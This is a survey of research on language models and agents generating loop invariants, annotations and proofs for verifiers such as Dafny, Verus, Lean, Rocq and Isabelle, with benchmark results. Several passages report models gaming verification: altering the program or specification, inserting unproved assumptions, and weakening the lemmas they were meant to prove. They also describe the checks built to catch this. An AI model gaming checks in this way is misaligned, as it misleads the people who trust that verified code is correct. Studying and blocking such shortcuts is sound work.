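Most of these systems send code to a company's servers, which many owners of sensitive software won't allow. The results are also hard to repeat. King and Koutavas note in *Learning from Mutants* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its programming interface in 2026, so nobody can rerun the early experiments that used it. Several groups have therefore turned to models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026), for example, pairs local models with ESBMC, a verifier for C.

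Small models are bad at this task without special training, and the obvious training data, invariants produced by Ultimate, doesn't help much. When Wei and colleagues trained a small model on these invariants, its verified proposals rose only from 419 to 431. Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, blame the form of the data. In one of their examples, x starts at 0 and y at 100, and each pass through the loop adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y. Ultimate produced an invariant with 21 alternatives in 603 characters, although 5x + 3y = 300 describes the whole relationship.

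Pinto and colleagues had a language model rewrite such invariants more concisely, then used a verifier to discard any rewrite that was false or didn't speed up the proof. Training on the cleaned data nearly doubled the share of correct invariants from two small Qwen3 models. A version with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) matched GPT-5.2 on total verification time.

King and Koutavas made training data by damaging correct invariants. They took 1,600 verified Dafny programs and applied 26 kinds of small change, such as deleting a clause or widening a range. One change turned "idx is at most the length of the list" into "idx is less than the length". Each training example consisted of a damaged invariant, Dafny's error message and the original invariant.

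The trained models were tested on 472 Dafny programs whose loop invariants had been removed. With a single attempt per program, the success rate of Google's Gemma-4-E4B rose from 8.1 to 50.8 per cent, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B from 9.3 to 53.6 per cent. Both had been trained on a mix of examples with damaged invariants and ordinary examples with missing ones. Training on the ordinary examples alone raised Gemma to 44.3 per cent, so most of its gain did not require the damaged examples. The damaged examples were meant to teach repair, but allowing five attempts instead of one added only about three percentage points for the best Gemma model and one for Qwen.

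### The programs in the tests

Almost all of these programs are short. Wei and colleagues compared the test sets of five systems:

| System | Programs | Average lines | Several loops in a program | Arrays or pointers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaM4Inv | 316 | 18 | no | no |
| Clause2Inv | 366 | 18 | no | no |
| Lemur | 180 | 20 | yes | yes |
| Loopy | 638 | 25 | yes | yes |
| Quokka | 866 | 52 | yes | yes |

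A typical program in the benchmark set has a few integer variables, one loop and an assertion at the end. LaM4Inv, a 2024 system, solved 309 of the 316 programs and Clause2Inv solved 312, so the set is no longer useful for comparing good systems. Li and colleagues added harder programs, but these still have only one loop and one function each.

The test sets also overlap. Programs collected for Code2Inv, a 2018 neural network, are also used to test Loopy and LORIS and, translated into Java, NeuroInv. Several good results may therefore come from the same loops. The programs have been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. Wei and colleagues reply that SV-COMP doesn't publish the invariants, which rules out copying them directly from the benchmark.

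Success on short loops is a poor guide to longer programs. King, Koutavas and Kovács wrote ten harder Java programs, with 2 to 12 loops and 29 to 152 lines each. NeuroInv succeeded on 62 per cent of these, down from 99.5 per cent on short loops, and asking the model directly succeeded on 14 per cent, down from 66. In 94 per cent of NeuroInv's failures, the model used up its attempts to correct its own reasoning before OpenJML had checked anything. The tests used o4-mini, a small model from 2025, and stronger models would probably do better.

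Even the hard programs are much simpler than a kernel such as seL4, which has interlinked data structures. Frama-C couldn't handle memory that a program requests while running, so Kamath and colleagues deleted such requests by hand where they didn't matter. The tests also come with the postcondition already written, so the model doesn't have to work out what the program should do.

King and Koutavas used Dafny programs that are closer to ordinary verification work, but they removed only the loop invariants and left in all the other annotations the proofs needed. The trained models still failed on nearly half of the programs.

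## Language models annotate whole functions (2023–2026)

A verifier often needs more than loop invariants. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, collected 110 short Dafny programs, and 56 per cent of them also needed helper assertions or lemmas. Proving an invariant may require an assertion, which may depend on a lemma, which may need its own termination measure. A failed check doesn't show which annotation is missing, so a language model has to decide what kind of annotation to add, where to put it and what it should contain.

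### One function from draft to proof

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoVerus*, describe a system that runs the model GPT-4o in three phases, modelled on how Verus experts work:

1. **Inference.** The model drafts loop invariants in five versions. If none of them works, AutoVerus tries merging them.
2. **Refinement.** Further prompts look for common omissions, such as the length of an array or a precondition that the loop needs.
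3. **Repair.** AutoVerus picks one of the verifier's errors and sends it to the model with advice for that type of error.

One of their examples is a Rust function that returns the first n Fibonacci numbers. After two phases it looked like this, slightly shortened (fibo is the mathematical definition of the sequence, and fibo_fits_i32(n) means that fibo(n) fits in a signed 32-bit integer):

```
fn fibonacci(n: usize) -> (ret: Vec<i32>)
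    requires fibo_fits_i32(n as int), n >= 2,
    ensures
        forall|i: int| 2 <= i < n ==> ret@[i] == fibo(i),
        ret@.len() == n,
{
    let mut fib = Vec::new();
    fib.push(0);
    fib.push(1);
    let mut i = 2;
    while i < n
        invariant
            2 <= i <= n,
            fib.len() == i,
            fibo_fits_i32(n as int),
            forall|j: int| 0 <= j < i ==> fib[j] == fibo(j),
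            fib.len() == n,
    {
        let next_fib = fib[i - 1] + fib[i - 2];
        fib.push(next_fib);
        i += 1;
    }
    fib
}
```

Verus rejected the last invariant because the list has only two elements when the loop starts. GPT-4o deleted that line and, before the loop, added an assertion that the list's length is 2.

Verus then reported two errors. The addition might overflow, and the invariant about the Fibonacci values might not survive a pass. AutoVerus dealt with the overflow first, because Verus doesn't try to prove anything about an expression that may be out of bounds. GPT-4o put this in front of the addition:

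```
assert(fib[i-1] as int + fib[i-2] as int < 0x8000_0000) by {
    assert(fib[i - 1] == fibo(i - 1));
    assert(fib[i - 2] == fibo(i - 2));
    assert(fibo(i - 1) + fibo(i - 2) == fibo(i));
    lemma_fibo_monotonic(i, n);
};
```

The number 0x8000_0000 is 2³¹, the first that is too large for the type. The inner assertions show that the sum is fibo(i). The lemma adds that fibo(i) is at most fibo(n), which the precondition limits. Lattuada and colleagues needed the same lemma for their own Fibonacci function. With it, Verus accepted the whole loop, but it couldn't yet prove the lemma. GPT-4o's first repair added the two assertions here:

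```
proof fn lemma_fibo_monotonic(n: int, m: int)
    requires n <= m,
    ensures fibo(n) <= fibo(m),
    decreases m - n
{
    if n < m {
        lemma_fibo_monotonic(n, m - 1);
        assert(fibo(n) <= fibo(m - 1));
        assert(fibo(m - 1) <= fibo(m));
    }
}
```

Verus could not prove the second assertion. The next repair attempt failed, and the one after it replaced that assertion with a more detailed argument:

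```
if m > 1 {
    assert(fibo(m - 2) + fibo(m - 1) == fibo(m));
    assert(fibo(m - 1) <= fibo(m));
}
```

When m is above 1, fibo(m) is the sum of the two values before it. Neither is negative, so fibo(m) can't be smaller than fibo(m − 1), which completed the proof. AutoVerus succeeds on this function in only about half of its runs, and not always with the same proof.

The finished function still contains an assertion it doesn't need:

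```
let mut i = 2;
assert(fib.len() == 2);    // redundant
while i < n
    invariant
        2 <= i <= n,
        fib.len() == i,
```

Since i is 2 on entry, the invariant fib.len() == i already requires Verus to prove that the length is 2. AutoVerus stops at the first proof that passes, so the extra line stays. To remove such lines, Faria and colleagues added a pruning step that deletes generated lines piece by piece and keeps each deletion if the program still verifies and verification takes no longer. After repairs, their programs were 63 per cent longer than handwritten versions, and pruning cut this to 11 per cent.

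### Where an assertion is missing

Mugnier and colleagues built Laurel for a narrower task, repairing Dafny proofs that fail because an assertion is missing. Laurel uses the verifier's error message to find where the assertion probably belongs, then shows the model similar assertions from the same codebase. Faria and colleagues report that Laurel, with GPT-4o and ten attempts per task, produced 56.6 per cent of 143 assertions taken from real codebases. A later tool, DAISY, can also supply several missing assertions at once. With GPT-4.1, it verified 63 per cent of programs missing one assertion, but only 32 per cent of those missing more than one.

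Other results also suggest that assertions and lemmas are harder for models than invariants. AutoVerus's repairs for failed assertions reduced the number of such failures 48 per cent of the time, while most of its other repairs worked more than half the time. Faria and colleagues estimated that each extra proof helper in a program's handwritten solution cuts a model's odds of annotating the program successfully by about 44 per cent. An extra line of code cuts them by about 7 per cent, and an extra line of annotation by about 5 per cent. The two programs that their best system never solved needed four and ten lemmas.

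### Keeping the program unchanged

A wrong annotation can't make the verifier accept a false claim, as long as the model only adds annotations. But most of these systems ask the model to return the whole file, so it can also change the program or the specification. In AutoVerus's main experiment, 326 of 2,637 candidate proofs contained such a change or a forbidden shortcut, such as an unproved assumption.

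*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a model changed "b := a+1" to "b := a" while adding an invariant. The system uses Dafny's parser to strip the annotations from the model's answer and rejects the answer if the remaining code differs from the original.

DafnyPro also prunes invariants, but while searching for a proof rather than afterwards. In one example, a method sets a variable p to the last index of an array just after a loop ends. The model had added an invariant requiring p to have this value already when the loop finishes, although its other invariants were enough to prove the postcondition. Earlier systems could waste several attempts repairing such an invariant. DafnyPro deletes non-inductive invariants, as Houdini does, but restores them if the proof still fails, in case one was necessary and only needs correcting.

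Its third component is a list of eight general hints written by an expert. One of them is this assertion, where a[..] means all the elements of an array:

```
assert a[..] == a[..a.Length];
```

In a loop over an array, the invariant usually describes the first i elements. When the loop ends, it describes the first a.Length elements, while the postcondition describes the whole array. These are the same, but Dafny may not equate the two without the assertion. On DafnyBench, the largest of the Dafny test sets used, the hints added about ten percentage points and pruning added about three.

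The dafny-annotator project trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead of using hints. The model adds annotations to a method one at a time until the method verifies. Dafny code is scarce, so the researchers generated synthetic programs, called DafnySynth, and trained the model on these and on part of DafnyBench. Training raised its success rate from 15.7 to 50.6 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues later trained two small models on the successes and failures of larger ones. With DafnyPro and five attempts per program, the two models successfully annotated 68 and 70 per cent of 197 DafnyBench programs kept out of the training data.

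### What repeated attempts add

DafnyBench consists of 782 Dafny programs, many of them from GitHub, with the assertions and invariants removed and the specifications left in. The 2025 result in the table is from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). The newest results are from *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), whose system records what went wrong in earlier attempts.

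| Model | System | Attempts per program | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | error messages only | several | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DafnyPro | up to 10 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | error messages only | several | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | none | 1 | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | AxDafny | up to 20 | 92.7% |

The 2026 model did about as well in a single attempt as the 2024 model did in several. But these scores include programs that verify without any annotations, which Yang and colleagues found make up 26.9 per cent of DafnyBench. If every system solved all of those, the success rate on the remaining programs rose from about 56 per cent in 2024 to 90 per cent in 2026.

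Error messages helped the models in the experiment on 110 Dafny programs. Faria and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 side by side and kept the better answer each time. The pair solved 47 per cent of the programs on the first attempt, 94.5 per cent within five, and 98.2 per cent within eight. When the models started afresh each time, without seeing any errors, they solved only 57 per cent within five. The models also had to write the preconditions and postconditions, using comments and tests as a guide. In a small trial of a related tool, seven master's students completed 86 per cent of their verification tasks with it and 42 per cent without it.

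Yang and colleagues assembled Verus-Bench, a set of 150 Verus tasks that all require annotations. AutoVerus, which works in three phases, solved 137 of them using GPT-4o, with up to three runs per task. The first phase solved 78, refinement another 22 and repair the remaining 37. Repeated prompting without these phases solved 67, even with ten minutes per task.

The newest score on Verus-Bench is lower. *KVerus* (2026) presents a system that looks up the current Verus documentation as it works. With Claude Sonnet 4 it solved 132 tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded. AutoVerus, with the same model, solved 87. An automatic annotator can go out of date, much as a proof can, and changes to Verus explain much of the difference, since AutoVerus had solved 129 tasks on a version released five months earlier. One change made termination measures compulsory, and the Fibonacci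 loop above has none.

### Writing the program as well as the proof

Bursuc and colleagues tested a harder task, which they call vericoding. The model receives only a formal specification and must write both the program and its proof. For most tasks, it gets five attempts.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
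| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The last column contains the study's headline figures, but anyone using a single model should expect the results in the column before it. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its proofs must deal with machine integers that can overflow. They also note that people writing Lean constantly see the state of the proof, while the models saw it only five times.

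A year later, Lean no longer looked like the hardest of the three. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) used VeriContest, a set of 1,007 programming-competition problems in Rust with Verus specifications. Their tool translates each program and specification into Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, with a median cost of $1.20 and a median time of 3.4 minutes per theorem. It could run Lean without limit between official checks, and no theorem took more than seven official checks. The researchers also had it write ordinary Verus proofs for the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, the best model had solved 14 per cent of the whole set in a single attempt.

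These models received finished programs, so their results aren't directly comparable with the vericoding scores. Writing both the program and its annotations is still harder. Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny specifications. GPT-5.5 solved 12 per cent of them in one attempt. AxDafny solved 56 per cent, but only 28 per cent of the hardest group. Of AxDafny's 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems, only 38 passed the competition's own tests. None gave a wrong answer, but 83 ran too slowly and six used too much memory. The specifications didn't limit running time or memory, and translating Dafny into Python also slows the programs somewhat.

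### Reasoning about pointers

Most of these programs work with numbers and arrays. C programs often use linked structures, in which each piece of memory holds a pointer to the next, and two pointers may point to the same location. Separation logic extends Hoare's method to such programs by letting annotations state that two parts of memory don't overlap and that the current code has permission to use them.

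Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, tested models on VeriFast, a verifier based on this logic. One of their examples adds a node to the end of a linked list. A loop moves the pointer curr along the list until it reaches the last node:

```
while (curr->next != 0)
/*@ invariant curr != 0 &*& lseg(head, curr)
    &*& curr->val |-> ?v &*& curr->next |-> ?cn
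    &*& lseg(cn, 0) &*& malloc_block_node(curr); @*/
```

The symbol &*& means "and, in separate memory". The term lseg(head, curr) stands for the chain of nodes from the head of the list up to curr. The arrow |-> gives the contents of a memory location and permission to use it. The invariant thus divides the list into the nodes already passed, the current node and the rest. (The last term records that the program requested the memory for this node, which VeriFast uses to detect leaks.)

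VeriFast can't reliably determine when to look inside a chain, so the programmer writes "open" to replace an lseg term with its contents and "close" to pack them up again. After each pass, a lemma must join the current node to the chain behind it. The function's 16 lines of code need 34 lines of such annotations, not counting the precondition and postcondition.

Fan and colleagues collected 303 C functions and described each in three ways, from plain English to nearly complete contracts. They compared ten models on 45 of the functions and ran the best three, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 303. VeriFast accepted 855 of the 2,727 answers, or 31.4 per cent. Gemini did best, with 44 per cent of its answers accepted when it received the fullest contracts. The average was 51 per cent for functions that handle memory in fairly simple ways, 31 per cent when the proof needed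 recursive definitions such as lseg, 12 per cent for concurrent code and 11 per cent for functions with loops.

The researchers then repaired 354 failed answers by hand and counted 1,652 errors. Only 6 per cent were logical mistakes, 23 per cent were syntax or type errors, and 71 per cent were annotations that made sense but omitted something VeriFast needed. Just over half of all errors left VeriFast without a required fact about memory, often because an "open", "close" or lemma was missing. Loop invariants accounted for fewer than 4 per cent, so the models probably did badly on functions with loops because of the other steps needed around the invariant. Many of these steps are routine, and an existing VeriFast option that inserts simple "open" and "close" lines could have fixed 39 per cent of the errors involving those lines.

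The gap between 31 and 98 per cent is therefore weaker evidence about the difficulty of pointers than it seems. The models tested with VeriFast were older, and each had one attempt and no error messages. Newer models also solved fewer than half of the 110 Dafny programs on the first attempt. The sharp drop for loops and concurrency is better evidence of difficulty, because the same models were tested under the same conditions.

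### Public answers, short programs and ready-made specifications

As in the loop-invariant tests, the models may have seen the programs in training, and many were on GitHub with their proofs. To check for signs of this, Faria and colleagues tested an old version of GPT-4 whose training data ended before their source programs appeared online. It did only seven percentage points worse than GPT-5.2 when neither model used extra reasoning or error messages. They also wrote ten new programs and found no sign that these were harder than the old ones after allowing for size, but ten programs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. In the VeriFast study, 50 of the 60 source programs were public.

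Serbanuta and colleagues have better evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 may have been trained on the Verus proofs for VeriContest, which were public before its release, but nobody had written Lean proofs of these theorems before. In one case, the model used essentially the same invariant as the published Verus proof. It may have reproduced the invariant from its training data or derived it independently, since a short loop often has only one natural invariant, but it still had to write about 150 lines of new Lean proof.

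The programs are also small. A Verus-Bench task averages 19 lines of executable code, and one of the 110 Dafny programs averages 23. *KVerus* compares Verus-Bench with CortenMM, the memory-management module of an operating system:

| Average per task | Verus-Bench | CortenMM |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of specification | 8 | 193 |
| Lines of proof | 10 | 195 |
| Loops | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| Lemmas | 0.07 | 13.9 |

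*KVerus* proved 52 of 166 CortenMM tasks with the same model that solved 132 of the 150 Verus-Bench tasks. The CortenMM tasks have almost no loops, so they require little skill at finding loop invariants. A model mostly has to find the right lemmas among the project's existing ones.

Except in the 110-program experiment and part of the VeriFast study, the models also received a formal specification, so they weren't tested on writing one. In VeriContest, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 48 per cent of first attempts at writing the specification from a problem's description, compared with 92 per cent for writing the code. Serbanuta and colleagues sell verification to companies whose software comes without a specification, and they don't yet know how well their results will apply to such software.

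## Agents write proofs for systems software (2025–2026)

The specification of an operating system function usually refers to data structures from across the project, and its proof relies on lemmas in other files. Since 2025, researchers testing language models on such code have mostly used them as agents, which run tools, read the output and try again without a person at each step. Agents can now prove most individual lemmas in several real systems. They do worse when they also have to work out which lemmas they need, or write the specification.

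### What makes systems harder

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems that people had verified with Verus. The systems include a memory allocator, a key-value store and a controller for Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers. The average task has 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 in Verus-Bench. Tasks from the Kubernetes controller average 2,037 lines, because their specifications describe how the state of the entire system may change. Handwritten proofs average 54 lines, of which only about one belongs to a loop invariant. Much of the rest is induction, case analysis and calls to lemmas.

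Large projects also develop their own proof commands and lemmas. In seL4, a program needs a capability, a kind of access token, to use anything the kernel manages. One lemma states that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers, swapping two capabilities doesn't create any. The handwritten proof takes three steps and depends on a specialised proof command and an earlier lemma about storing a single capability. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on this lemma. Both models misused the command and cited lemmas that don't exist, and several rounds of error messages didn't help.

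In concurrent programs, the order of events matters too. Two threads that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a proof has to cover them all. There are too many to list, so the proof usually specifies which thread may use which memory at each point.

### What an agent does between attempts

AutoVerus chooses its next prompt according to the type of error, while a general coding agent leaves that choice to the model. Galois' 2025 account *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, might deal with a theorem that seems unprovable. It writes a to-do list, searches the project for the theorem, runs Lean to see the errors, reads the relevant definitions and documentation, proposes a fix and runs Lean again.

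Sometimes the theorem is wrong. One lemma in the Atmosphere operating system stated that if you remove the first element of a sequence, the remaining sequence doesn't contain that element. After Verus rejected several of its proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried the sequence [1, 1], which becomes [1] and still contains 1. The model then added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates, and Atmosphere's developers agreed with the change.

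The agent depends heavily on the verifier. Sonnet 4.5 ran Verus about ten times per task on average, and only 3 per cent of its successes took just one run. In one case it succeeded after 50 runs. It also searched the Verus standard library for lemmas and examples of correct syntax.

Agents also take forbidden shortcuts, as the model did in AutoVerus. Without a tool to detect these shortcuts, Claude Sonnet 4 took them on 14 per cent of tasks and Sonnet 4.5 on 7 per cent. When the agents could run such a tool themselves, the rate fell below 1.5 per cent for every model.

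### Different agents for different models

Yang and colleagues compared two agent designs, an ordinary coding agent and VeruSAGE, which they developed from AutoVerus after interviewing people who wrote two of the systems. The ordinary agent had a short prompt, access to Verus and a copy of Verus's standard library. In VeruSAGE, a planner reads the errors and a log of past attempts, then picks one of more than 16 specialised helpers for techniques such as induction or arithmetic on bits. VeruSAGE stops after 20 steps or 20 minutes.

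VeruSAGE can also accept an unfinished proof with more errors than the previous version, whereas AutoVerus selects the version with the fewest. For example, splitting a hard assertion into cases may replace one error with three easier ones. VeruSAGE accepts the split if it resolves the original error and causes no new errors elsewhere.

| Model | Ordinary agent | Cost per task | VeruSAGE | Cost per task |
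|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | $0.80 | 41% | $0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | $1.30 | 56% | $0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | $6.70 | 58% | $1.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | $5.60 | 67% | $1.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | $13.70 | not tested | |

VeruSAGE's instructions helped the weaker models, which often got the syntax wrong, but hindered the stronger ones by forcing them to take small steps. On one memory-allocator task, Sonnet 4.5 found the proof after ten VeruSAGE steps, but past the time limit. With the ordinary agent, it added 53 lines and finished on its third try, after two and a half minutes.

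Memorised proofs don't explain these results. Atmosphere's code was not public when Anthropic trained the two best models, yet Sonnet 4.5 solved 83 per cent of the Atmosphere tasks and Opus 4.5 solved 93 per cent, about the same as their overall rates.

Atmosphere also had proofs its developers hadn't finished. One file contained ten unproved lemmas, which Sonnet 4.5 completed in 12 minutes for $11 after identifying five lemmas in the file that needed correcting. It then completed 23 of 25 functions elsewhere in the project, at an average cost of $8.45. In total it finished 33 of 35 proofs (94 per cent), but people had already written much of the proof for 17 of the functions. Sonnet 4.5 finished 16 of those 17 using the partial proofs, but only six of them when it had to start from scratch.

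Human work also contributed to the main results, because in 460 of the 849 tasks the model was given the statements of lemmas from the original proof and could assume they were true. Without the lemmas, Sonnet 4.5's success rate on these tasks fell from 71 to 57 per cent. Opus 4.5's fell only from 92 to 87 per cent, but its average cost rose to $52. On the Kubernetes controller, Opus 4.5 solved 41 per cent of these harder tasks, at $96 each, and one failed attempt cost more than $500.

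The controller's proofs often require strengthening an invariant until it is inductive, as with i ≤ n in the summation loop, but here the invariant describes the state of a whole cluster. Sonnet 4.5 also had trouble with definitions that developers had hidden so that other parts of the project would rely only on lemmas about them. The model tended to keep looking for the definition when the lemmas were enough.

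These tests put everything a proof needed into one file. In a small trial with the original multi-file projects, Sonnet 4.5 solved four of five tasks. It ran out of quota on the fifth after spending an hour and more than $40.

### A whole library of lemmas for concurrent programs

Researchers have spent more than a decade developing Iris, a separation logic for concurrent programs, in Rocq. The RustBelt project uses it to prove that Rust's standard tools for sharing memory between threads are safe. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026), Kan, Kan and Ertel removed the proofs of thousands of Iris lemmas and had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, write new ones.

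Their system, Aria, gives the agent one lemma at a time, without instructions on how to prove it. Rocq checks each attempt. If a step fails, Aria returns the line, the error message and the remaining goal. The agent can retry up to 30 times in the same conversation, where it can see its earlier attempts. Aria may continue that conversation for the next few lemmas in the file, which are often related, but it starts a new one after six lemmas because a long history slows the model down.

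| Lemmas | Number | Proved | Proved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core of Iris | 4,257 | all | 79% |
| Rust libraries in RustBelt | 217 | all | 73% |
| reglang, a library about regular languages | 318 | all | 76% |
| Parts of Iris not yet translated into Lean | 72 | all | 90% |

The core of Iris took about 380 hours of model time, without human intervention. Its slowest lemma took 4.7 hours. Earlier language-model systems had proved only about one in eight of the reglang lemmas.

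Aria also checks that the agent hasn't deleted or weakened the lemma it was supposed to prove. It blocks new axioms and proofs marked as unfinished, and it stops any step that runs for more than five minutes, since some proof commands can search forever.

Opus 4.7 may have seen Iris's public proofs in training. The agent had no internet access, and Kan and colleagues report that its nontrivial proofs differ from the originals, but they don't say by how much. The Lean results are better evidence, because nobody had written those proofs in Lean, although Rocq versions existed.

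Experts had already chosen every lemma in these libraries, so the agent never had to decide which intermediate facts would be useful. Most of the 4,257 lemmas are also about the logic itself rather than any particular program. The RustBelt lemmas are closer to ordinary software verification, and they took more than twice as long on average.

The choice of model mattered more for long proofs. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, proved all 40 lemmas in one Iris file, though it took about seven times as long as Opus 4.7. It often failed on proofs longer than about 50 lines, while Opus 4.7 completed some that were longer than 200.

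### Searching for seL4 proofs step by step

He and colleagues used much smaller models and gave them much less freedom. They trained the models on 181,887 examples from seL4, each pairing the state of an unfinished proof with the next step in the human version. A search program then builds the proof:

1. The model suggests 128 possible next steps from a promising state.
2. If Isabelle rejects a step, the program tries to repair it. It replaces the names of nonexistent lemmas with similar real ones, or combines the same lemmas with another common proof command.
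3. Isabelle's counterexample finders identify states that cannot lead to a proof, and the program discards them along with duplicates.
4. The program continues from the states that the model's probabilities favour.
5. If the search runs out of attempts, Sledgehammer, which sends goals to automatic provers, tries to finish the most promising states.

For a theorem about adding signed machine numbers, the model generated 8,445 possible proof steps. About 44 per cent led to duplicate states, and 52 per cent of the rest led to states with a counterexample, which left about 2,250 worth considering.

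With a model of 7 billion parameters, the system proved 77.6 per cent of theorems that weren't in its training data, compared with 40.3 per cent for Sledgehammer alone. The system proved only about 20 per cent of theorems whose original proofs were longer than ten lines. The theorems it proved made up just 36 per cent of the total length of the original proofs. This figure is probably a better guide to the labour it could save, since the seL4 team's effort rose roughly in proportion to proof length. He and colleagues put the saving at 71 per cent if people write the beginning of each proof, but that average counts a one-line proof as much as a fifty-line one.

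| | Yang and colleagues | Kan and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Rust systems in Verus | Iris core in Rocq | seL4 in Isabelle |
| Best model | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistral-7B, trained on seL4 |
| What the model writes | the whole proof | the whole proof | one step at a time |
| What guides the search | the model | the model | a fixed program |
| Success | 94% | 100% | 77.6% |

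The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the proofs and the models were different. Without training, the small model solved no theorems with the same search. When He and colleagues used DeepSeek, a much larger model without that training, to suggest the steps, the full search solved 52 per cent of a sample of 200 theorems, against 70 per cent with their trained model. They didn't test a leading model working freely as an agent with Isabelle, so their results don't show that seL4 proofs need a fixed search.

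### Writing a whole verified repository

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 software projects translated into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. In the sample project, a bank ledger, one specification requires that creating an account that doesn't exist yet gives it a balance of zero. In the main test, the agent writes all the functions and the proofs. In a second version, it receives the code and writes only the proofs. The agent has 90 minutes per project.

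| Model | Projects completed, code and proofs | Projects completed, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

GPT-5.5 proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications in the main test at its higher setting. Its failures were concentrated in 16 projects, whereas an even spread would have left several in almost every project. Nine of the 16 had more than ten unproved specifications each. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a project typically depended on the same few missing invariants.

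In nearly all the completed projects, some lemmas were used to prove several specifications. The researchers used GPT-5.5's finished proofs to measure how long a chain of lemmas each specification needed, with each lemma depending on the one before. When the code was supplied, the other runs proved 80 per cent of the specifications that needed no lemma, but only 39 per cent of those that needed a chain of four or more.

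When agents wrote the code as well as the proof, they could choose code that was easier to prove correct. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one and proved all 250 specifications, while the same agents proved 201 with the original algorithms. But agents usually settled on their code early, and when a proof got stuck, they kept working on the proof and rarely changed the code.

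Some of the failures come from the time limit. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 hadn't started a proof for about 78 per cent of the specifications they left unproved. GPT-5.5 had usually attempted its hardest ones, and 14 per cent of its failures occurred because the grader rejected forbidden shortcuts. The projects include no concurrent protocols, because these were too hard to translate into a Lean project of reasonable size.

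### Fixing real bugs with proofs

Programmers usually start from a bug report in ordinary English. *SWE-Proof*, a benchmark that Ma, Mikek and colleagues published in September 2026, adds formal specifications and proofs to 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs using the official fixes as a guide, and a series of automatic checks and attempted refutations screened the results.

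In one report, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the calculated boundary to contain every point of the plot, and each of the boundary's four sides to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, an enormous boundary would satisfy the specification.

A fix may call hundreds of existing functions, and verifying them all would take too long, so the benchmark describes the unchanged ones with axioms that were tested but not proved. The verifiers also can't check ordinary Python in a large project, so the agent writes the fix twice, once in a form the verifier can check and once as a Python patch. The proof covers only the first version, and language models judge whether the patch matches it.

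Ma and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 with three different verifiers:

| What the model received | Patches that passed the project's hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The report alone | 85.0% |
| The report and a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The report and the location of the faulty code | 88.2% |
| The report, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

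A correct specification helped the model a lot, but writing and proving its own did not. Part of that gain comes from the extra information, since a correct specification settles questions the report leaves open.

Only 56 per cent of the model's own specifications passed a separate audit. The specifications rarely allowed an incorrect version of a function they described. Those that failed usually covered too little of the required change. For example, a fix might involve three functions while the specification described only one, so the proof would be valid even if the other two were wrong.

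Hidden tests also miss mistakes. The researchers used language models to search for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the official fix. Counting every such patch as a failure lowered the model's score with the report alone from 85.0 to 58.2 per cent. This count may be too strict, because some differences could involve behaviour the report did not specify.

### What the person still did

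The Galois researcher used Claude Code to formalize in Lean a 2009 paper on concurrent programs that the researcher had worked on 15 years earlier. The agent wrote a plan, and the researcher acted as "project manager", starting each stage and checking the results. The agent first stated the theorems with placeholders for their proofs, then filled in the proofs later. The researcher wrote almost no Lean. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines.

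Most requests needed another round or two of guidance. The agent sometimes kept trying the same failed approach, especially when a change to a central definition affected much of the project. The worst mistakes were rare misunderstandings that caused no error in Lean. The agent wrote them into its comments and later relied on those comments. Finding and undoing these mistakes took so long that the researcher thought the work had probably been slower than doing it by hand.

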